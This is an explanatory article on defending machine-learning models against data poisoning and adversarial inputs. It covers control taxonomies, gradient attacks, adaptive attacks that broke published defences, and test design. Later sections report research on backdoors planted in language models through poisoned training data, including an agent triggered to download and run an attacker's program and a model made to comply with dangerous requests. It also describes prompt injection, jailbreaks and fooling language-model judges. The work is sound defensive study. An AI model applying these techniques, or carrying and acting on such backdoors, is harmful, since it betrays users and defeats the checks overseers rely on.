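# Engineering controls against data poisoning and adversarial inputs: building resistant models and filtering their inputs and outputs

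## Poisoning, adversarial inputs and the two groups of controls

Data poisoning and adversarial inputs are two ways of making a machine-learning model misbehave. Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, while an adversarial input is one that an attacker gives a finished model so that the model handles it wrongly. Both work because a model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following written rules. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until the outputs fit the examples well enough. Anyone who can influence the examples can therefore influence the parameters. During inference, the later stage, the parameters stay fixed and the model processes inputs it has not seen before. Anyone who can send inputs at this stage can search for ones that produce bad outputs.

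The two stages can overlap. A shop's recommender may retrain every night on the day's clicks. A chatbot may fetch company documents while it answers and add them to the model's input (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Tampering with those documents also counts as data poisoning, even long after training has ended, because they influence the model's behaviour much as training data do.

### The attacks

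Sabotage poisoning spoils a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs. Suppose a shop's recommender learns from customer reviews. An attacker uses fake accounts to praise one product, and ordinary shoppers then see it recommended more often than it deserves.

A backdoor is behaviour that poisoning plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. A bank's fraud model, for example, might detect fraud as well as before but approve any transfer of one particular amount. The OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats*, part of an open guide that practitioners maintain under the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, shows how little a backdoor can differ from other poisoning. In its example, an attacker adds pictures of houses to the training data for a missile's camera and labels them as fighter planes. A good test set contains houses,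 so testing may well expose the fault. If the added pictures show only houses with a white cross on the door, the test set will probably contain none, and the attacker can later paint the cross on a real house. Inspecting the model's parameters doesn't help either, because people can't interpret them.

Evasion attacks change the input to a model, not its training data. For example, a spammer rewords a message until it gets through the filter, while keeping the same offer. Slight, deliberate changes produce an adversarial example, such as a traffic sign with a few stickers that drivers read correctly but a car's vision system misreads. To measure resistance to such attacks, researchers set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change to an input that the test allows. The OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* distinguishes changes spread thinly over a whole image from visible patches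 in one spot, which are the practical choice on real objects. It also distinguishes attackers who want any wrong answer from those who want a specific one.

Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive instructions and data in the same stretch of text. Parameterised queries solve a similar problem in databases by keeping commands and data strictly apart, but prompts have no equivalent. For example, a chatbot that answers questions about cars may copy text from a web page into its prompt. If an attacker has added an instruction to that page, the model may follow it instead of the user's. This is called indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instruction.

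A jailbreak gets a language model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse. For example, a user who is refused forbidden instructions may ask for them again as dialogue in a play. The OWASP AI Exchange reasonably classifies jailbreaks as direct prompt injection, but jailbreaks and other prompt injections require different protection. A model that refuses every harmful request may still forward a user's mail on a stranger's orders, since forwarding mail is harmless in itself.

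### What an attacker knows and what an attacker can touch

An attacker with the full model (the white-box case) can calculate which way to push each part of an input. The fast gradient sign method, an early attack by Goodfellow and colleagues, does so in one step:

p = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, l))

Here x is the input, l its correct label, θ the model's parameters, and J the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss. The method uses only this direction, not the gradient's size, and moves each pixel by ε. The resulting perturbation is p.

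An attacker who sees only the model's answers (the black-box case) has to find those directions by trial. Confidence scores make this easier, because the scores for two nearly identical inputs reveal the slope between them. A label alone reveals much less. The OWASP AI Exchange estimates that a typical evasion attack takes thousands of queries for an attacker with no inside knowledge, and roughly a tenth as many for one with full knowledge. Limiting queries therefore slows an attack. At one query a minute, 10,000 queries take about a week. Some attackers have partial knowledge, for instance of the model's architecture or training data but not its parameters.

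Other attackers practise on a similar model that they trained, bought or downloaded, then use the finished input on the target. Such a transfer attack may need no practice queries on the target. Rate limits, hidden confidence scores and checks for suspicious series of inputs cannot interrupt a search on another model, and OWASP removes all three from its list of controls for this case. It also removes them for backdoors, because the person who planted a trigger does not need to search for it. Keeping the model secret may not help much either. In *Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.3*, published by the security training organisation SANS Institute, Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) point out that attackers can prepare on equivalent public models where these exist. An attacker may also know the defence, and an attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack.

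Attackers differ in what they can access as well as in what they know. An attacker may reach the training data at a supplier, in transit or in storage, or may enter records that the system later learns from. Some attackers reach the model and alter its parameters or replace it with another, either at a supplier, during development or after release. Inputs are the easiest to reach because any user can send them, and in a RAG system so can anyone able to edit a page that the system reads. A backdoor attack typically needs access first to the training data and later to the inputs, so defenders can stop it at either point.

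Whether a control works also depends on where the tampering happens. One of OWASP's controls adds noise to training data to break up triggers. It doesn't stop an attacker who can edit the data after the noise is added, so OWASP AI Exchange suggests a separate, trusted training environment where engineers apply the control last.

### The split between engineering and filtering

The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* sorts more than 50 controls into four categories. One covers management: governance, suppliers and conventional security such as access rights. Another limits the damage, by keeping sensitive data away from the model and restricting what it may do. The remaining two hold the technical defences against poisoned data and hostile inputs. OWASP calls the first of these "data/model engineering" and places it during development. Its main controls are:

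- data quality control, which looks for manipulated samples before training;
- more training data, to outnumber the poisoned samples;
- training data distortion, which uses noise, smoothing or compression to spoil triggers;
- adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with correct labels to the training set;
- adversarial robust distillation, in which a second model learns from the softened outputs of a first;
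- evasion-robust models, whose output changes little when the input changes little;
- poison-robust models, which engineers prune or retrain so that they lose any planted behaviour;
- model ensembles, in which several models learn from random parts of the data and the odd one out loses its say;
- model alignment, which trains and instructs a model to behave as intended.

The other group is "model I/O handling", which filters or stops suspicious inputs and outputs at run time, or raises an alert:

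- anomalous input handling, for inputs unlike the training data;
- evasion input handling, for single inputs that show signs of adversarial crafting;
- unwanted input series handling, for runs of inputs that look like a search;
- prompt injection handling, which cleans and checks the text that enters and leaves a language model;
- input distortion, which disturbs a precisely crafted input before the model sees it;
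- sensitive output handling;
- rate limits and obscured confidence scores, which slow an attacker's experiments.

Being on these lists doesn't prove that a control works against poisoning or evasion. The engineering group also includes bias testing and federated learning, in which many organisations or devices train a shared model without pooling their data. OWASP AI Exchange itself warns that federated learning gives poisoners more to attack, because some participants may be malicious.

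OWASP assigns both groups mainly to data and model engineers, and says that the run-time work draws on statistics, linguistics and machine learning. Its individual entries differ slightly, labelling rate limiting as an information-security control and anomalous input handling as an AI engineer's control. In practice the division of labour depends more on who trained the model, which also partly determines which group of controls many organisations can use. A company that uses a hosted model cannot screen the supplier's training data or redo the training. It can ask for evidence that the supplier did this work, and it remains responsible for its own prompts, retrieved documents, output handling and monitoring. If the company fine-tunes the hosted model, it shares the engineering work with the supplier.

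### How SANS and NIST sort the same controls

Two of the eight categories in the SANS guidelines, "Data/Model Engineering Controls" and "Model I/O Handling", match OWASP's almost word for word. This is only weak evidence that the split is the natural one, because SANS wrote its guidelines to align with the Exchange, and the Exchange's founder, Rob van der Veer, contributed to them.

The details still differ. Abugharbia and colleagues place guardrails under limits on model behaviour, although their own glossary defines inference guardrails as filters on inputs and outputs. They describe adversarial robust distillation as passing robustness from a larger model to a smaller one, while OWASP describes it as a way of smoothing the boundaries between a model's decisions. Two organisations could therefore report using the same control but have implemented different measures.

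The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organizes its guidance by attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) first separates predictive AI, such as classifiers, from generative AI. It then classifies attacks by the stage of the life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Mitigations are grouped by the attack they address, with separate sections on mitigating evasion, direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection. The headings do not distinguish between development and run time.

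NIST's "availability poisoning" corresponds to sabotage poisoning. NIST lists targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning separately, while OWASP treats them as one. It also lists prompt injection under four attacker goals: disrupting a system, corrupting its results, compromising privacy, and misuse. A filter that catches requests for forbidden content addresses misuse but may do nothing about the other three. NIST's arrangement suits readers with a particular threat in mind, but OWASP's is better for deciding which team does what.

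Crossing the two arrangements gives four cells, here with one control in each:

| | Data and model engineering | Input and output filtering |
|---|---|---|
| **Poisoning** | Fine-pruning: remove neurons that the task does not need, then retrain on clean data | STRIP: disturb an input at random several times and flag it if the answer hardly varies |
| **Adversarial input** | Adversarial training: train on adversarial examples with correct labels | Feature squeezing: compare the answers to an input and to a less detailed copy, and flag a large difference |

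The two filters in the right-hand column disturb the input in much the same way but flag opposite results. STRIP flags an input when the model's answer stays stable, because a trigger forces its output whatever happens to the rest of the input. A finely tuned perturbation tends to break when detail is removed, so feature squeezing flags an input when the answer changes. A sturdy trigger could therefore pass feature squeezing, and a team that has installed one filter should not assume that it also protects against the attack in the other row.

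### Controls that cross the line

Screening training data works like run-time filtering but happens before training. OWASP's data quality control removes samples that deviate strongly and raises an alert about those that deviate moderately, as a run-time filter does with inputs. Screening belongs with the engineering controls because it acts before training and cannot help a model that has already learned from poisoned data. Its mistakes are also harder to notice. If it wrongly discards a rare but valid sample, the model becomes slightly worse at rare cases and possibly nobody notices, whereas a user whose harmless input is wrongly blocked at run time can complain. With RAG the difference in timing shrinks, since the same screening applies to documents that may reach a prompt minutes after somebody wrote them.

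Some entries in OWASP's lists belong to both groups. STRIP is listed under training data distortion, although it inspects inputs to a model already in use. A model ensemble requires development work, because each model must be trained on its own random part of the data, but it offers protection only with a run-time rule for ignoring the model that disagrees with the others.

A run-time filter is often a trained model itself, such as a detector network that has learned to tell ordinary inputs from adversarial ones, or a language model that judges whether a text contains an attack. OWASP AI Exchange warns that an attacker can craft an input that fools both the detector and the main model, and that crafted text can influence a language model used as a judge. Somebody could also poison the filter's own training data. SANS describes an auditor model that acts as gatekeeper for a larger system,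 where anyone who tampers with the auditor or its prompt may get inappropriate responses past it. Such a filter needs engineering controls and attack tests just as the main model does, and buying one adds another supplier whose training data the buyer has probably never seen.

Some defences need both a change to the model's training, which falls under engineering, and a matching procedure when the model is in use, which falls under filtering. Applying random transformations to every input makes adversarial examples harder to compute, but it can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, so engineers have to retrain the model with the same transformations. Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input, likewise works well only with a model trained on noise. If separate teams own the two parts, one team can ship a model trained without the noise while the other's procedure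 keeps running, with worse results and no error message. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends versioning models, prompts, policies and thresholds together and retesting after any of them changes.

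## Deciding how a control will be tested

A team that picks a control before designing the test tends to test what the control does well, and such a test can always be found. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) puts this as an informal theorem: for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops that attack but is still not robust. For example, a filter that blocks one known phrase gets a perfect score on a test made of that phrase. If the team writes down beforehand what the attacker may do and which result counts as failure, passing the test is some evidence that the control works.

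Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give an example of a claim that outsiders can check: 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full access to the model and may change each pixel by at most 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody could refute the claim if it left out the attacker's access or the limit on pixel changes.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge and budget

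These assumptions about the attacker make up the threat model. The attacker's goal has to be an event that a tester can count. For a malware detector, that event is a malicious program passing as harmless, and it may not matter to the test if the detector flags a harmless program as malicious.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adopts the rule from cryptography that evaluators should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, and that only something like a key should be secret. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. Noise drawn afresh for each input meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

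The attacker's budget, meaning how much the attacker may change, depends on the attack. For images it is usually ε, the most that each pixel may change. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers are rarely limited this way, but a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions too. For malware the size of the change hardly matters, as long as the program still does its damage. A poisoning test needs a limit on how many training records the attacker can add or alter.

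Computing time is a poor limit to set on the attacker in a test. Athalye and colleagues count two defences as equally robust even if it takes the attacker ten seconds to generate each adversarial example against one and one second against the other. A limit on queries is different because the operator can enforce it.

### Choosing the measures

An attack success rate needs a stated denominator. Suppose testers pursue 10 goals with 20 attempts each, and 10 of the 200 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 5%. The rate per goal could be anywhere from 10%, if all the successes were on one goal, to 100%, if each goal was achieved once. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of such rates mix incompatible quantities, much like comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.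 Two rates are comparable only if they refer to the same kind of attacker, the same range of goals and the same way of counting attempts. The judge, which is the person or program that decides what counts as a success, must also measure the intended thing in both cases.

Tests should report clean accuracy alongside the attack success rate, because a model can resist attacks and still perform badly on ordinary inputs. Tests of a filter should also report its false-positive rate. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting results at every possible threshold, since a filter can catch more attacks simply by flagging more of everything.

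How much the false-positive rate matters depends on how rare attacks are. Take a million inputs of which 100 are attacks, and a filter that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs:

- true alarms: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- false alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At two minutes per alarm, reviewers would spend about 337 hours finding 99 attacks. To make half the alarms real, the team would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.01% without losing any detections. A test on equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs hides this problem, because 99% of the same filter's alarms would be real in that test.

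Testing should also measure how much computing time a control takes. One of the detectors that Tramèr and colleagues examined ran the model on thousands of noisy copies of each image. A version of another defence took about a second to clean one image, and adding adversarial training would have taken roughly ten years of processor time.

### Known attacks and why they are not enough

The usual first attack on an image classifier is projected gradient descent. It repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps:

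xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, l)))

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. If a step takes the image more than ε from the original, Proj moves it back within that limit. Carlini and colleagues report that on common image sets the search usually converges within 100 to 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. Testers should also run the attack on the same model without the defence, because an attack that fails there is broken.

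A control that fails at this stage needs no further testing, but a pass proves little. Athalye and colleagues examined nine vision defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which were supposed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that adversarial examples still existed but following the gradient no longer led to them. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

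Gradients can become useless for several reasons, and each has a remedy for the attacker:

- Rounding and similar steps have no usable slope. The attacker runs the step normally but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- Random changes to the input make any single gradient unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- A long loop of computations can shrink the gradient to nothing or blow it up. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

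Thermometer encoding, one of the broken defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on ten levels becomes 1111110000. In its original evaluation, it kept 50% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues attacked it using a smooth approximation of the encoding, which reduced accuracy to 1% at about half that ε and to 0% at the full value. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had scored 80%, but the new attack reduced this to 30%, well below the result for adversarial training alone. Training against a weaker attack had not made the model resistant to this one. Of the nine defences, only the two that used adversarial training without obfuscated gradients kept their claimed results, which were a modest 47% accuracy under attack for one and 15%, at half the ε, for the other.

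### Attacks designed against the defence

Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors in 2017, when almost nobody tested defences against adaptive attacks. By 2020 nearly everybody did, but Tramèr and colleagues still at least partly bypassed all thirteen defences they chose from the main machine-learning conferences, using well-known techniques. Many of the original testers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the one they were testing.

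One of the thirteen defenses shows what refitting an attack involves. The detector adds random noise to an image and flags it if the model's scores for the classes shift too much. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on small photographs at ε = 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues found that some existing attacks failed because they made the model unusually confident, and others because they stopped so close to the boundary between two classes that a little noise returned the image to its original class. Ordinary images have neither trait, so the new attack took an ordinary image of another class and adjusted the attacked image until the model gave both the same scores. The detector caught 17% of these attacks, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise and needed more computation. When the attack also averaged over the noise, detection fell to 0%, below the rate at which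 the detector flagged harmless images.

One detector built from adversarially trained models still kept 37% accuracy under attack, down from a claimed 55%, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless images. Tramèr and colleagues explain why they doubt that a stronger attack would reduce its accuracy much further, but they offer no proof.

They also insisted that no automated tool can replace an attack designed by hand. AutoAttack, the leading automatic suite at the time, had been tried on four of the same defences, and it only partly broke two that they broke completely. Language models have since weakened that claim a little. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built an agent that broke 75% of exercise-style defences but only 13% of real ones, and a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Newer models would probably improve on these figures from March 2025.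 Like image defences, language-model defences have failed against adaptive attacks, which researchers used to get past twelve of them in 2025.

### Signs of a misleading test

Some results cannot occur when an attack works properly. The following signs, from the 2018 paper and the 2019 guide, suggest that the attack is at fault and the defence only looks strong:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
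- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.
- Random search within ε finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger ε does not raise the success rate.
- Unlimited changes do not bring success to 100%. At ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can do better than guess.
- Doubling the number of steps still raises the success rate, which means that the testers stopped too early.
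- The testers used only the attack that the model had trained on.
- The report gives separate averages for each attack. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the images, both score 50%, yet an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image.

Thermometer encoding had shown one of these signs in its designers' results. Adversarial examples from another model cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack cut it only to 80%.

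Programming errors can produce similar oddities. In one of the thirteen defences, two versions of the same attack that normally differ by a few percentage points succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues read the code and found that it left out the sign operation in the formula above. They could only have guessed at the cause without the code, so a buyer has good reason to ask for it, or at least for permission to run outside attacks. A clean result on the whole list still doesn't prove that a defence works, and the 2019 guide warns against treating its checklist as a sufficient test.

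### One attempt or many

Testers of hosted language models rarely have gradients. They have the model's replies, so the result depends heavily on how often the attacker may try and what the attacker learns in between. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the ICML 2026 conference, measured this with 21 scenarios, such as a reviewing assistant that reads a forged note from a supposed authority. One language model attacks and another defends. The attacker sees the earlier replies and may try up to 15 times, while the defender starts each round in a fresh session and remembers nothing. Three models took turns in both roles, for 945 contests in all:

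| Defender | Contests lost in the first round | Contests lost within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

All three would have passed a one-round test. The curve was still rising at round 15, so the figures in the right-hand column aren't maximums. Jain and colleagues' conference abstract gives a range of 8.3–19.0% after 15 rounds, which leaves the gap just as wide. However, part of the gap exists because the designers revised their scenarios to let attacks succeed over several rounds. The results show that a single attempt can be very misleading, but they don't give a factor for scaling other one-round results.

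A smaller experiment tested whether attackers succeed by learning from earlier attempts or simply by making many. With 15 attempts each, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers who could not won none. The choice of attacker also matters, because a weak attacking model can make any defender look safe. In the main matrix, Opus won 53 of its 315 contests as attacker and GPT-5.4 won only 17.

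The scoring rule also changes the totals. Jain and colleagues counted 108 successes with their main checks and 152 with a broader search for forbidden text anywhere in the output. In one scenario, the broader search raised the count from 0 to 24 of 45 contests. Some of the extra cases only repeated text that the attacker had supplied, so the higher count isn't necessarily the better measure.

An attack that fails in every test may still succeed sometimes. If it succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in 300 independent attempts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at p ≈ 0.0099. Testers who see no success in 300 attempts can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 1%. For n attempts with no success, this upper limit is approximately 3/n. It applies only to the attack tested. The limit is much higher with fewer trials. Jain and colleagues give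 9.6% for their result of 0 in 36 contests.

Even 1% is a lot if the attacker can keep trying. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. A control that stopped all 300 test attacks may thus still fail more often than not against somebody who tries 100 times.

Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who learns from each reply can do better than the formula predicts. Repetition can also achieve much less, for example if the 1% average comes from one request in a hundred that always works and 99 that never do. In tests with 100 harmful requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found that raising the temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks its words, hardly changed the average success of single attempts until the highest values. But it greatly changed how the chances of success varied between requests, which determines how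 much repeated attempts help. Testers should therefore repeat each request and report the results per request.

### Measured robustness and certificates

Attacks can only show that a model is at most so robust, because a better attack may lower the figure tomorrow. A certified defence works from the other side and proves a minimum. For an input x and a classifier F, the distance that matters is

r* = inf { ‖x − x′‖ : F(x′) ≠ F(x) }

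the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer. A certificate gives a radius r smaller than r*, so no attack within r can change the answer, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Some methods prove this exactly by tracing every possible change through the network, which is too expensive for many large models. Randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies, works with almost any architecture, but its guarantee holds only with high probability.

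A certificate doesn't guarantee that the model's answer is right or that the input is clean. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that returns the same answer for everything, which is certified on every input but useless. If an attacker has already pushed an image across the boundary into a wrong class, the model may certify the wrong answer, and r then measures how far the image is from being classified correctly again. A fair report counts only test inputs that the model classifies correctly and certifies at the stated radius.

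The proof also covers only the kind of change it was written for. A certificate for limited pixel changes usually doesn't cover rotation, and a certificate against evasion generally doesn't cover backdoors. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes Shadow Attack, which makes changes that are larger than the certified radius but hard for people to see, causing the model to issue a certificate for the wrong answer.

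Each certificate applies to one input, so a good score on a test set does not certify new inputs. The system has to compute a certificate for each input a user sends. Showing that certificate to the user can help an attacker, because it identifies a region with no adversarial examples and so narrows the search. Cullen and colleagues recommend restricting certificates to people with trusted access to the model.

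## Controlling where training data comes from

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a language model by getting poisoned text into its training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to poison a certain percentage of the set, such as 0.1%. This made large models look fairly safe, since 0.1% of their training data is more text than an attacker could plausibly publish.

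### How few documents are enough

The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 language models from scratch. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, much of it from the public web. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The team trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and trained three models for every combination of model size, dataset size and number of poisoned documents.

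Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger word, then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learns this pattern writes gibberish whenever the trigger appears in its input. To measure the effect, the team had each model continue 300 texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations, which rises as text becomes less predictable. At an increase of 50, the text was already visibly damaged.

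The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model was no less vulnerable, even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

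The number of documents needed varies slightly with model size. In the charts in Anthropic's summary of the study, the smallest model took longest to learn the backdoor from 250 documents, and its perplexity rose only about half as much as that of the larger models. With 500 documents, the curves overlap. The threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents, but the team tested no counts in that range.

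In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues used a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original training and varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned samples again had similar attack success rates per prompt. Poisoned samples were less effective when many were packed into one batch, the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

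They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining and uses example questions and answers. The planted behaviour was more harmful here, as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with dangerous requests when a trigger phrase followed them. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples in a set of 100,000 as in a set of 1,000. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, the German backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the whole set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. The learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters, mattered more. The attack needed only 20 poisoned examples at the highest setting, compared with 90 at the lowest.

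### What clean training did to the backdoor afterwards

In some of the Pythia runs, the team stopped adding poison once the backdoor worked almost every time, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, at speeds that varied with how the team had mixed in the poison. With only three cases to compare, the researchers declined to explain the difference. In a further run, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each equal drop took several times as much training as the one before.

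After clean training, the backdoor in that run was somewhat weaker but also more precise. Just after poisoning, phrases that merely resembled the trigger sometimes activated it too. Clean training soon stopped this, removing near misses that might have helped a tester find the backdoor.

Clean fine-tuning worked better. When the team put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 ordinary examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Examples aimed at the planted behaviour worked faster still. After about 100 German questions with English answers, the backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo switched languages on fewer than 30% of triggered prompts, and similar training almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. The team could write these examples because it knew what had been planted, but a developer without that knowledge could do so only by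 luck.

### Harder behaviours and larger models

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic later training, and the behaviors the backdoors triggered, writing gibberish or German, do little harm. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably concludes that the result makes poisoning through the data supply more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

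Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a more dangerous backdoor, which made an AI agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text and turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data. The later training used clean data and consisted of fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

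One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which may well occur on that company's machines without the attacker putting it there. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. With a trigger made of rare characters, the largest agent did so on only 10.5% of the prompts. Without a trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks.

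The backdoor survived clean training here, although targeted training had nearly removed it from Pythia. The two results are compatible because Hu and colleagues' later training stages taught the agent how to use a command line but included nothing that contradicted the planted rule.

They also tried much less poison with the rare trigger. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% in the comparison run with 0.1% poison. They ran each lower dose only once, and a run with twenty times as much poison scored 0.8%, so the low figures are noisy. The results still suggest that 250 documents is not a universal threshold. The 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish, but they had only a faint effect on an agent that had to learn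 a harder behaviour and keep it through later training.

This doesn't refute the near-constant number, because Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share. Theoretical work may eventually show when each matters. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) analyses a simplified learner in which each sample informs one randomly chosen coordinate of the model. If the number of coordinates grows with the data, most coordinates never receive a poisoned sample. If samples far outnumber coordinates, each coordinate receives many clean and poisoned samples, and the randomness averages out. The theory therefore predicts that poisoning scales differently in these two regimes.

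### Adding more clean data

To outnumber the poisoned samples, as the OWASP AI Exchange advises, a team can collect more data or make small variations of existing samples.

The idea is sound for anything that behaves like an average. If k of n product ratings are fake and each lies d stars above the honest average, the overall average moves by

k · d / n

If honest buyers give a product three stars, 300 fake five-star ratings raise its average by 0.6 stars when there are 1,000 ratings in total, but by only 0.06 when there are 10,000.

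Dilution probably failed because the trigger occurs only in the poisoned documents. The clean documents contain no examples of the right behaviour after the trigger, so training on them does little to counteract the backdoor. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the extra clean text they are trained on. But when the team doubled the clean data without changing model size, the backdoor still took hold after about the same number of poisoned documents.

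For fine-tuning, the team fitted a formula in which the number of poisoned samples needed grows roughly as log log n, where n is the size of the dataset. If the number is proportional to log log n, it rises by about a quarter when the dataset grows from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well, but in any formula that fits these results, the amount of clean data has only a small effect on the number of poisoned samples needed.

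OWASP limits its advice to cases with few poisoned examples. The advice still fails against backdoors, even when poisoned examples are as rare as 250 documents in 260 billion tokens. According to the Exchange, the model may also forget rare but valid examples along with the poison, or it may overfit.

Collecting more data from the same open source can even make matters worse. Suppose one document in a million is poisoned. A team that collects 100 million documents gets 100 poisoned ones, too few for the gibberish backdoor. If it collects 250 million, the poisoned share stays the same, but the team gets 250 poisoned documents, which is enough for the attack to work.

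Extra clean data should still help against sabotage poisoning, because ordinary inputs appear in both the clean and the poisoned data, and the two train the model toward opposite answers. This is an inference from the arithmetic above, since neither Souly's nor Hu's team tested sabotage. It also assumes that the attacker can't add more fake reviews, so the new data should come from a source the attacker can't reach, such as verified purchases.

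For backdoors, then, it matters more to control what gets into the training data. Anthropic argues that access was always the attacker's main difficulty, because an attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could simply make the page longer. It calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned samples first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. This advantage helps only defenders who still have the data and know where it came from.

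### Recording sources and restricting who can write

The first control is to record each dataset's provenance: where it came from and what has happened to it since. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests recording the origin and version, a hash that identifies the exact copy, every processing or augmentation step, and the person or supplier responsible. This record can quickly grow long, such as when a company buys a model that a vendor trained on data from two other sources, one of them labelled by a fourth party, and then fine-tunes the model on its own data.

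A record of where data came from is mainly useful after somebody discovers a bad source, when the team has to find every dataset and model that used its data. The record doesn't detect poison, and it depends on honest entries. OWASP warns that suppliers may give false or incomplete accounts of their data.

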